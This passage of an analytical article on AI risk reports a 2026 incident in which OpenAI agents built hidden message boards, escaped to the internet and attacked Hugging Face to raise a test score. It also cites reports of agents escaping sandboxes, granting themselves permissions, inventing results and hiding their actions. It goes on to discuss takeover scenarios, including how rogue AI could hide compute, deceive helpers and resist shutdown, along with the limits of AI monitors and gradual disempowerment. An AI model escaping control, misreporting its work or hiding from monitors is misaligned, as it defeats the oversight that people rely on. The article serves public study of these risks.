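People made mistakes too. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the staff who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected server, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had built another board. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it had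 in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but by then it had studied the attack and knew what to look for.

The outside inquiry could check only part of this account. OpenAI limited it to 7 to 13 July and to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards or the full extent of the damage, and they could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, too many to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. The Indian Express reports that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found the model's analysis "very credulous" towards the agents' own reasoning.

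Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them, though they saw no sign that it had. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from it, but he doubts that investigators will be able to assume this in future. An investigation that depends on the honesty of a model closely related to the one being investigated cannot rule out a hidden motive, and this becomes harder as models get better at writing convincing explanations.

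Other companies have had incidents too. In May 2026, before the break-in, METR published a risk report based on internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents had broken out of test environments, given themselves extra permissions, invented results and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their restrictions to cheat on tasks, and both Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents with rogue agents that were smaller in scale than OpenAI's.

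These cases make it hard to blame the July attack on one careless company. They do not give a rate, because a count of incidents leaves out the tasks agents completed without trouble. Companies in the United States choose whether to report such events, so the true number may be higher. METR wants independent researchers to run the models involved and trace their behaviour to particular parts of their training. Only such an inquiry could establish whether agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances.

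### A near-takeover or a set of faults

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. In the Hinton Lectures of 2026, he said that recent events were roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, says Christiano thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

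Andrew Ng, founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, sees "engineering problems to be solved". In a talk in New Delhi reported by NDTV Profit (2026), he compared AI to aviation, where nobody can control an aircraft perfectly but engineers have made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He also said that companies gain publicity, investment and protection from competitors by exaggerating the danger. Nobody blames a hammer when someone dents a wall with it, but Ng warned that a business may find it convenient to blame a rogue AI.

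Much of the record supports Ng. OpenAI set its agents tasks that none of its models had ever solved, ran them without its usual protections and failed to act on early warnings. It can correct all of these mistakes, and the hundredfold drop under its normal safeguards suggests that such corrections work on present models. Ng is also right about responsibility, because the company chose the test and the conditions. But the hammer is a poor comparison for the cause of the damage, because a hammer moves only where someone swings it. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and several of the agents noticed that they had no such instruction.

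Christiano's comparison is strongest on ability. Hundreds of agents divided up the work, found previously unknown security flaws, and kept their access for days before anyone intervened. The two elements he finds missing, hostility to human control and an ambition to take over, are the ones sceptics have always doubted. The attack shows that agents can cause serious trouble without either, since they broke into another company to get a better test score, but it can't show that more capable agents would acquire them. Nobody knows whether the remaining half is harder than the first, and if it is, "more than halfway" is not a fair description.

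Ng's comparison with aviation also assumes that AI failures will remain small enough to study and that the evidence will remain reliable. Engineers learned from air crashes because each crash left everyone else free to ground the aircraft, study the wreckage and change the design. Cotra is not sure there will be another warning before it is too late. Christiano adds that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

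The next generation of models should make it easier to choose between these readings, though perhaps only slightly. If the faults are ordinary ones, agents should misbehave less often under the new safeguards and continue to behave well as they become more capable. If Christiano is right, they may also appear to misbehave less often in tests, but only because they have become harder to catch, as METR feared when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A low rate of detected cheating would fit both views unless investigators could also examine what the models had learned in training.

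## How machines could take control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 controlled a research cluster until OpenAI's staff intervened. In a takeover, machines would have to keep control of far more than that while people tried to take it back. In his Hinton Lectures, Christiano says that after a takeover, AI systems would "call the shots". A president who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Machines would need more than one ability to get to that point.

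### What a takeover would need

Machines would need a reason to keep power after taking it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), describes how a model might come to have one even if it wanted only a high score on its current task. If the task is hard enough, the surest way to a high score is to take over the grading. If people would object to that, the model might have to gain control of the whole company without anyone noticing, and then keep extending its control to protect what it had already taken.

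Mowshowitz suspects that many people don't believe this part, and he lists ways the process could stop. The AI might get its score and lose interest in the cluster, or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage. The motive is much more plausible in a model whose goals outlast its task.

Copying would make AI systems numerous. Christiano told a Toronto audience that if progress continued as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But these systems would all run on chips that somebody owns, so agents working against the owner could use only as much computing power as they could hide or explain away. Even a small share might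 be enough to do a lot of work. If OpenAI's computing power can do the work of 20 million researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimated, agents that misused 1 per cent of it would have the equivalent of 200,000. They would also have to cooperate without being detected, and each additional copy might make a mistake or report the others.

To run outside its maker's data centres, an AI system would have to rent or steal computers, and it might be able to earn the rent honestly. Christiano cited a test from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, that gives AI systems freelance jobs of about ten hours each. The share of jobs they completed acceptably rose from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year, as reported in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A system that could do such work might support itself online if banks and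 customers didn't check its identity. Renting enough chips to train a better model would be much harder, because few companies own that many and they would look closely at an unknown customer. A rogue system could probably find computing power most easily inside the company that built it.

Machines would need people too, at least at first, to sign documents, move equipment and give orders that other people obey. An AI system could hire, persuade, deceive or threaten people, and some of them might never learn whom they were working for. It would not have to win over a majority, since coups have succeeded with a few army units while the rest waited to see who would win. But a plan with many helpers is fragile, because any of them might talk to the police, and investigators would have AI systems of their own.

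Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power would be much harder for AI than many people in AI safety suggest. He takes the escapes and break-ins of 2026 seriously but doubts that they foreshadow rogue AI overthrowing governments by force. He quotes Cotra's scenario, in which people hand more and more work to AI agents until a rogue swarm controls an AI company and the development of later systems. By then, governments and militaries may depend entirely on those systems.

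In Cotra's version, the army already runs on the machines' software, so they don't have to defeat it. This could happen only if governments allowed that dependence. A country whose forces could still communicate, move and fight without the AI company's systems would be much harder to seize. Steckler adds that poorly controlled military AI is already a large danger, even without a takeover, and that many remedies for it would also reduce the risk of takeover.

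To last indefinitely, the machines would also have to manage without human upkeep. Power stations need staff every day, and data centres need people to replace failed parts. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company and on many other suppliers. Robots would have to do all this work and build more robots as well, and nothing close to that exists. But machines could take control much earlier if people kept working for them, willingly or not, as conquered populations usually have. They would have to manage without human upkeep before they could kill everyone and keep running.

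The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites that judgement and says AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

### Three scenarios

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the most sudden of the three stories in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company called Galvanic builds a model, Sable, that does much of its reasoning in a form its makers can't read. The company runs it on 200,000 chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable concludes that it would do better with more resources and less supervision, and hides this. It gets a copy of itself out of the company, acquires money, recruits and manipulates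 people, and eventually releases an engineered disease.

The disease is not an attempt to kill everyone, because Sable still needs human labour at that stage. People come to depend on AI for treatment, so they give it more computers, and robots gradually replace the workers who have died. Humanity dies out later, when the machines remake the planet for their own purposes.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the Sable story as a forecast. They compare humanity to someone playing a strong chess program, who can't predict the moves but can be sure of losing. However, a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while Sable starts with almost no resources, so the analogy works only if greater intelligence can make up for that. *The Problem* (2024), from their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states their conclusion without the story. It argues that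 if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives people more chances to intervene. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its research, and China steals one of its models early in 2027. Later that year, staff find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

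The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. The American and Chinese systems make a secret deal under cover of a peace agreement, robots take over more and more of the economy, and in 2030 the machines kill nearly everyone because people are in the way. In the other, the committee stops using Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can read, and control stays with a very small number of people.

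After publication, the authors moved their expected dates several years later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. These revisions affect how soon the committee would meet, but a model of research speed cannot predict its vote.

Christiano asks what would happen if a failure like the July attack occurred with the AI systems of 2028. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he thinks such systems might come to see humans as their main obstacle and try to reduce the risk of interference. They would prefer people to be distracted, or to rely on information the machines had already tampered with. An AI could then take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, gaining strength at each step until it displaced humanity.

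The three stories depend on different conditions. Sable has to outwit everyone while it is still weak, which requires a large lead in ability and almost no warning. Agent-4 needs a committee that sees the evidence and continues anyway. Christiano's version requires only a failure that spreads faster than people can contain it, without a sudden leap or a reckless vote. This makes it the easiest to check in advance, because companies can measure how far such failures spread and how long staff take to notice them. But it also requires agents that wanted test scores to come to want control of the world, and Mowshowitz's account of why they would is no more than plausible.

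None of these stories is evidence that a takeover will happen. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. Their writers would reply that machines could take control in many other ways. That may be true, but the machines would still need most of the same things, including a lasting motive and a way to get past human opposition.

### Why switching the machines off might be hard

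In his second lecture, on 10 November 2026, Christiano doubted that people could simply shut the systems down, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. He argued that an AI system working against a government or a company could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government took dramatic action to reassert control, the system could also create confusion, so that someone on the street would not know whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or technology company abusing AI.

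People can become attached to a model without any such scheme. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot that people liked, in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it to paying customers within days. Far more people would oppose a shutdown that stopped hospitals, banks and offices from working, and many of them would have good reasons.

Any country or company that gave up its AI systems while its rivals kept theirs would also be at a disadvantage, and Christiano expects this to make agreement harder. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his November interview, undoing a failure like July's might also do a company too much harm once much more powerful systems were involved.

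Theft or leaks could make stopping less useful. In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that if a company delayed releasing a very powerful system for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. American officials might then decide that development was unsafe when an adversary already had the technology, and would have to choose between continuing with something they thought dangerous and stopping while the other country went on. Gibbs quotes him as calling this "one of the most likely ways" to reach an extremely bad situation.

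Christiano also expects little warning, partly because models can tell when someone is testing them. He thinks AI could go from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman within a few months. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an off switch may not be enough, partly because problems are hard to detect, people depend on AI, and systems run in many places at once.

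All these difficulties are smaller in the first days of a failure, when a company's own staff can shut down a computing cluster without asking the public or another government, if they notice the failure. Christiano's argument is strongest for a later stage, when much of the economy runs on AI systems and rival countries have copies. He concludes that developers should slow down now, until they have the means to slow down later.

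### Takeover and extinction

Christiano thinks many people would probably die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable. But he treats these deaths as a separate matter, because a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone survived.

Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation because people live in many places and circumstances, and some might adapt to almost any disaster. A complete account has to show how a hazard from AI would affect the physical world, why it would spread, why nobody could stop it, and why no group of survivors would last. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

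The paper borrows failure-mode analysis from engineering, which traces how a system might fail and which barriers would prevent it. It doesn't estimate probabilities. It also describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but concedes that the two have no common unit and that a growing gap would not prove that control was already inadequate. The paper is useful mainly as a check on arguments that jump from "advanced intelligence" to "everyone dies".

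In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for a scenario that would refute it, considering nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. For each, they used published research and the judgement of specialists to assess whether it could kill everyone and what an AI would have to do to bring this about.

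Vermeer and colleagues thought the main obstacle to an AI causing human extinction was that people are so numerous and adaptable. They considered nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone. Even an attack on the most flammable cities would put less soot into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, and some isolated communities might never catch it, so an AI would have to find and kill the survivors. Severe enough global heating would leave people no refuge, but causing it would take industrial production on a scale hard to conceal.

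The RAND team could not show that AI would be able to cause extinction by any of these means, but they could not rule it out either. They concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of important physical systems, through the computers that run them
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, while avoiding detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintenance

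Machines could take control before they were able to do without people. In both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the machines keep most people alive until robots can replace them. If that is right, machines would still need the people they ruled for some time, perhaps years.

RAND's first requirement, that machines deliberately aim to cause extinction, is more disputable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction as a side effect of machines using the planet for something else, much as people who drain a marsh kill its frogs without meaning to. RAND's requirement makes sense while machines are weak, because killing scattered survivors would take an effort they would make only on purpose. It makes less sense once machines have an industry large enough to change the whole climate. But an industry of that size could exist only after the machines had taken control, so the side-effect argument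 does little to explain how they would take it.

The study is also limited by its reliance on known means. A superintelligence might think of something the specialists did not, but since nobody can say what, this is more a reason for uncertainty than for expecting extinction.

### Dependence, rival machines and the need for experiments

Machines that rely on human-run industry would seem to have a strong reason not to attack it. The usual reply is that people would rely on the machines too, so the outcome would depend on who could last longer without the other. Chips last for years, so losing the factories that make them would weaken the machines only slowly, whereas a city without payments or deliveries would be in trouble within days. People would have the advantage in electricity, however, because a data centre stops soon after its fuel runs out. The machines therefore have the most reason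 not to attack where people can still run power stations and cut off supplies without the machines' help, and less reason as people hand that work over.

Another objection is that many AI systems could watch one another. People may have to rely on this. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so people will need AI systems to review other AI systems.

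How well this works depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten AI monitors misses a plot 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten will miss it 10 per cent of the time. Monitors might also join the plot. The few agents that resisted the July attack didn't stop it, but they hadn't been instructed to act as guards. Systems from rival companies would also have less reason to trust one another, and the secret deal in *AI 2027* requires each side to believe that the other won't expose it to the humans. The objection is strong if companies use monitors with different training and reward them for reporting what they find.

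A further objection is that intelligence can't replace experiments, which take time. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and played better than any human within three days. But Go has exact rules, so the program could play millions of perfectly simulated practice games. Nobody can simulate a living cell, a factory or a parliament as exactly. According to Patel's summary, Christiano answers that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans little chance of competing with it.

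He may be right about some abilities. Breaking into computers is fairly close to Go, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the software, and a company with millions of users has plenty of conversations its systems can learn persuasion from. But new weapons and robot factories need materials, laboratories and repeated tests. This need for experiments would slow Sable, which depends on new biology and new machinery, more than it would slow the spread from company to company that Christiano describes. Even in Christiano's version, the machines would have to deal with armies, unless governments had already made those armies dependent on the same systems.

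## How humans could be displaced without a takeover

Humans could be displaced without a fight, because they would hand over work and decisions to machines a little at a time, often for good reasons. Other species are better models for such a loss than the dinosaurs.

### What other species can tell us

The extinction of the dinosaurs gives no reason to think that greater intelligence brings down a dominant group. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for about 150 million years, mostly as small animals, without displacing them. They grew large and spread into the vacant habitats only after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and every kind of dinosaur except the birds died out.

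The large animals that vanished after humans arrived are a closer comparison. Australia and the Americas lost most of their large mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, in the thousands of years after people reached them, though researchers still dispute how much a changing climate contributed. The human role is clearer in New Zealand, where the moa, flightless birds that were in some cases taller than a person, had survived many changes of climate but disappeared within about two centuries of the first human settlement.

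Hunters could wipe out a species without wanting it gone. If a slow-breeding species can grow by at most 2 per cent a year and hunters kill 4 per cent of it annually, the population halves about every 34 years, too slowly for any one hunter to see much change. Africa kept more of its large animals than other continents did, and a common explanation is that Africa's animals evolved alongside human hunters and had time to become wary. Humans would have far less time to adapt to machines, although they can study the danger and pass laws about it.

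AI researchers more often mention gorillas. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), gave the name "the gorilla problem" to the risk that humans will end up in the same position. Mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to over a thousand because people decided to protect them. Grauer's gorillas, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, declined steeply as people fought wars and opened mines in their forests. Gorillas had almost no influence on either outcome. A species can therefore survive, and even recover, after it has lost control of its future. But unlike gorillas, which had no part in designing humans, people can try to build machines that care what happens to humans.

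These comparisons seem to assume that people dominate other animals because individual humans are more intelligent. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human dominance rests mainly on culture, the store of knowledge and skill that each generation inherits and adds to. He cites the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate a local fern, nardoo, without knowing how to prepare it safely.

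If Henrich is right, a single machine more intelligent than any person could still be unable to do to humanity what humanity did to gorillas. Without laboratories, suppliers or practical experience, it might be as helpless as Burke. But language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so machines already have much of the accumulated knowledge that made humans dominant. They lack skills that nobody has written down, but this lack would protect people only until machines learned those skills too. Henrich's point is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden takeover by one machine than against displacement, which could happen once machines did most of the work of preserving culture and adding to it.

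### Work that does not pay enough to live on

Tractors replaced horses for economic reasons, and the economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that human labour would lose its central role in production in the same way.

For a long time, better machines increased the demand for horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to an article by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. The essay *Learning more from horse employment history* explains how steam power could have this effect. After the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to 1 in about three years. But trains also brought goods and passengers that horses carried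 to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine had the opposite effect because it could eventually do almost everything a horse did. By 1960 the US horse population was 85 per cent below its peak.

Leontief's forecast has not come true so far. US unemployment has mostly stayed far below its 1982 level, and median real wages have not fallen. This is what one would expect if computers, like railways, had taken over some tasks and created others. But it is weak evidence about the effects of machines that could do every task.

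Economists often answer the horse comparison with the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties produce more in total if each does the work for which it gives up least, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can inspect 20 houses or draft 200 contracts in a day, while a person can inspect 10 houses or draft 2 contracts. The machine gives up ten contracts for every house it inspects, and the person gives up only a fifth of a contract. So the person should inspect houses, and ten inspections free the machine for half a day to draft 100 more contracts.

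The person therefore has useful work, but the principle does not determine the wage. Nobody will pay more for ten inspections than it costs to have a machine do them, which is half a machine's daily rent. Suppose a machine costs $50 a day in parts and repairs and needs one plot of land for its solar panels, while growing a person's food takes two plots. While machines are scarce, their owners can charge far more than the machines cost to run. But machines are easy to copy, so competition then brings the rent down to that cost.

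| Situation | Rent of one plot | Rent of a machine | Person's wage | Person's food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines scarce | $10 | $400 | $200 | $20 |
| Machines plentiful, land cheap | $10 | $60 | $30 | $20 |
| Machines plentiful, land expensive | $50 | $100 | $50 | $100 |

In the last row, so many machines compete for land that a plot costs five times as much. The person still has a comparative advantage in inspecting houses and earns more dollars than in the row above, but a day's work now buys only half a day's food. With these numbers, the wage stops covering food once a plot costs more than about $17.

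Horses were better off than this person in that tractors didn't compete with them for hay, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Horses lost their work anyway, probably because they also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time, none of which the tractor made much cheaper.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the argument with a standard model of production. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as technology that can replace human workers at every task. In the model, output depends on labour, capital (such as factories and roads) and land, each raised to a power, and the powers add up to 1. If the powers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and machines multiply the supply of labour by 1,000 while nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 6 per cent of its original level. If machines multiply capital by 1,000 as well, the wage falls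 only to about 50 per cent, and technology that doubled productivity would make up the loss. A shortage of factories and roads could thus cut wages quickly, while a shortage of land would do so slowly, unless land is harder to economise on than the model assumes.

Barnett thinks innovation may well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not for ever, because technology has physical limits. Even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

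Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, models an economy in which enough computing power can do any job. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and making craft goods probably isn't. Any bottleneck work that only people could do would stay fixed and hold back the whole economy, so machines end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. A person's wage settles at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, much as the house inspector's wage depends on the rent of a machine. Jobs that remain entirely human pay less than that, because otherwise someone would automate them.

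Total wages still don't fall below their level before AI in this model. A group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much outside it. Restrepo accepts that this argument fails if land and energy are scarce, because workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and he points out that people would collect the higher rents as long as they owned the land.

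Even if wages do not fall, labour's share of total income falls towards zero in the model, because computing power keeps growing and the human workforce does not. Restrepo says the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in the world he describes nobody would miss them. He puts the computing power of a brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. On these numbers, all computers together could match 100,000 brains at most, so labour's share would take a long time to vanish. But Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If that is right, machines need far less computing power to do a person's job than these figures for the brain suggest.

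Barnett stresses that low wages need not leave people badly off, because they could live on dividends, state payments or charity. Their security would then depend on whether machine owners and the governments that taxed them continued to provide for people whose work they did not need.

### How institutions could come to serve people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. They suspect that this dependence matters more than the steering, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

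In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If machines did the work, households would have less to spend and firms would have less reason to produce for them. A company that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would speed up the change. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich, but most economic activity has little to do with them. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or other necessities.

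Ideas, customs and stories have also depended on people, because they spread from one person to another. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear along with them. If AI systems came to write, recommend and even consume most of what circulates, a belief could spread without benefiting any human, and it could do more harm before it died out. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage and spread mostly because people were curious about it, so the example falls short of a culture that runs without people.

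Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used machines as police and clerks would have much less reason to keep its citizens content, and could suppress protests more easily. The nearest existing cases are rentier states, which depend on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

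Kulveit and colleagues argue that, even without misaligned machines, a healthy government could not make up for a failing economy just by taxing the machines' profits and sharing them out. Citizens who lived on state payments would depend heavily on a government that no longer depended on them economically. Companies could also spend their profits on changing laws and opinions, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

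The evidence from rentier states is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. This suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them, if they are strong before the money arrives. But oil did not replace Norway's teachers, soldiers or nurses, so its government still needed its people for almost everything else, and no state has yet stopped needing all of these workers at once.

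Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out organised resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse and none that would slow it down. People react to expectations as well as events, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail. The expectation of superior machines could therefore cause strikes, bans or conflict long before the machines arrived. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

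He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about social conflict, though they do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that each institution people might use to resist would be under the same pressure. Timing strengthens this answer, because a general strike works only while the economy needs the strikers. People therefore have the most power to resist early on, when the harm is small and AI is making many of them better off. Jedlička's point about expectations is the best reply, because people who foresee the loss could act while they still have that power.

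### Selection, dependence and the "handover"

Companies and governments might choose wisely in most cases and still end up with AI systems that weaken human control. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, and that it usually favours selfish ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at humans' expense. By that definition, an AI system behaves selfishly, even without a selfish motive, if it helps engineers build a successor that is more intelligent but harder to understand.

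Even a small competitive advantage can be enough to displace humans. Suppose that 1 per cent of the AI agents in business spend money without asking anyone, and that firms prefer them because they are quicker. If the ratio of these agents to those that ask first rises by 10 per cent every three months, they will make up half of the total after about 12 years, without any firm having decided that machines should control most spending.

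Selection can also work in people's favor. Dog breeders selected for obedience, and customers and regulators can reject AI systems that ignore instructions. But breeders could select against biting because they noticed when a dog bit someone. A business is less likely to notice that it delegates slightly more to AI each year, especially if its profits are rising. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for traits that buyers like or can't see, and much weaker for open disobedience.

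In *Human Compatible*, Russell worries about what happens to people who delegate too much to machines. Each generation, he writes, has had to learn civilisation's knowledge again from the one before, which has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning in total. If machines can store and use that knowledge, people lose much of their reason to learn it. He compares the result to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people depend on a machine they no longer understand. A 2023 paper by Russell and Andrew Critch, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes companies that automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies. Eventually they form a closed "production web" that doesn't need people as workers or customers, and so has no commercial reason to protect them.

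In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, gave a similar warning: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He thought AI was likely to outperform the best people in nearly every field, because it now lacked practical knowledge and experiments, not intelligence. Progress might then become too fast for humans to understand or monitor. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic had announced after working with Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as still unverified.

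Wang called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He praised Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for urging companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. Doing so might slow an intelligence explosion, but it would do little to prevent the displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which happens because AI products serve customers so well. The response to Wang's post gives Jedlička some support. On the same day, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

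### Whether ownership, votes and law would keep people in charge

Humans can protect themselves in ways that horses never could. The newspaper column *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) repeats Leontief's joke that horses with a vote might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress". Slides by Brynjolfsson (2017) quote a blunter version that he wrote with McAfee: "humans can revolt".

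Ownership could keep people comfortable even if their work were worth nothing. If humans owned only 1 per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would together have ten times today's income. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing what it earns. Without a scheme like this, people who own no shares or land would get nothing from the growth. Even owners could lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners, who held a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families still stayed rich for generations.

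Property rights protect people only as far as they are enforced. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machines would need property law to deal with one another, and that robbing humans would make every other owner feel less safe. This would give machines a real reason to respect human property, but the law reliably protects a weaker group only if the stronger group counts its members as fellow owners. European settlers in North America, for example, upheld property law strictly among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

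Votes protect people better while officials, soldiers and judges are human, because some of them will refuse to serve a government that ignores an election. People therefore have a reason to keep humans in those posts even where machines would do the work better. Kulveit and colleagues recommend requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They also want faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, since the more such rules cost companies and countries, the more they gain by evading them. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They may be right about the process as a whole, but several of these rules are ordinary legislation that a democracy could pass before the pressure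 to evade them became strong.

### Those who would accept succession

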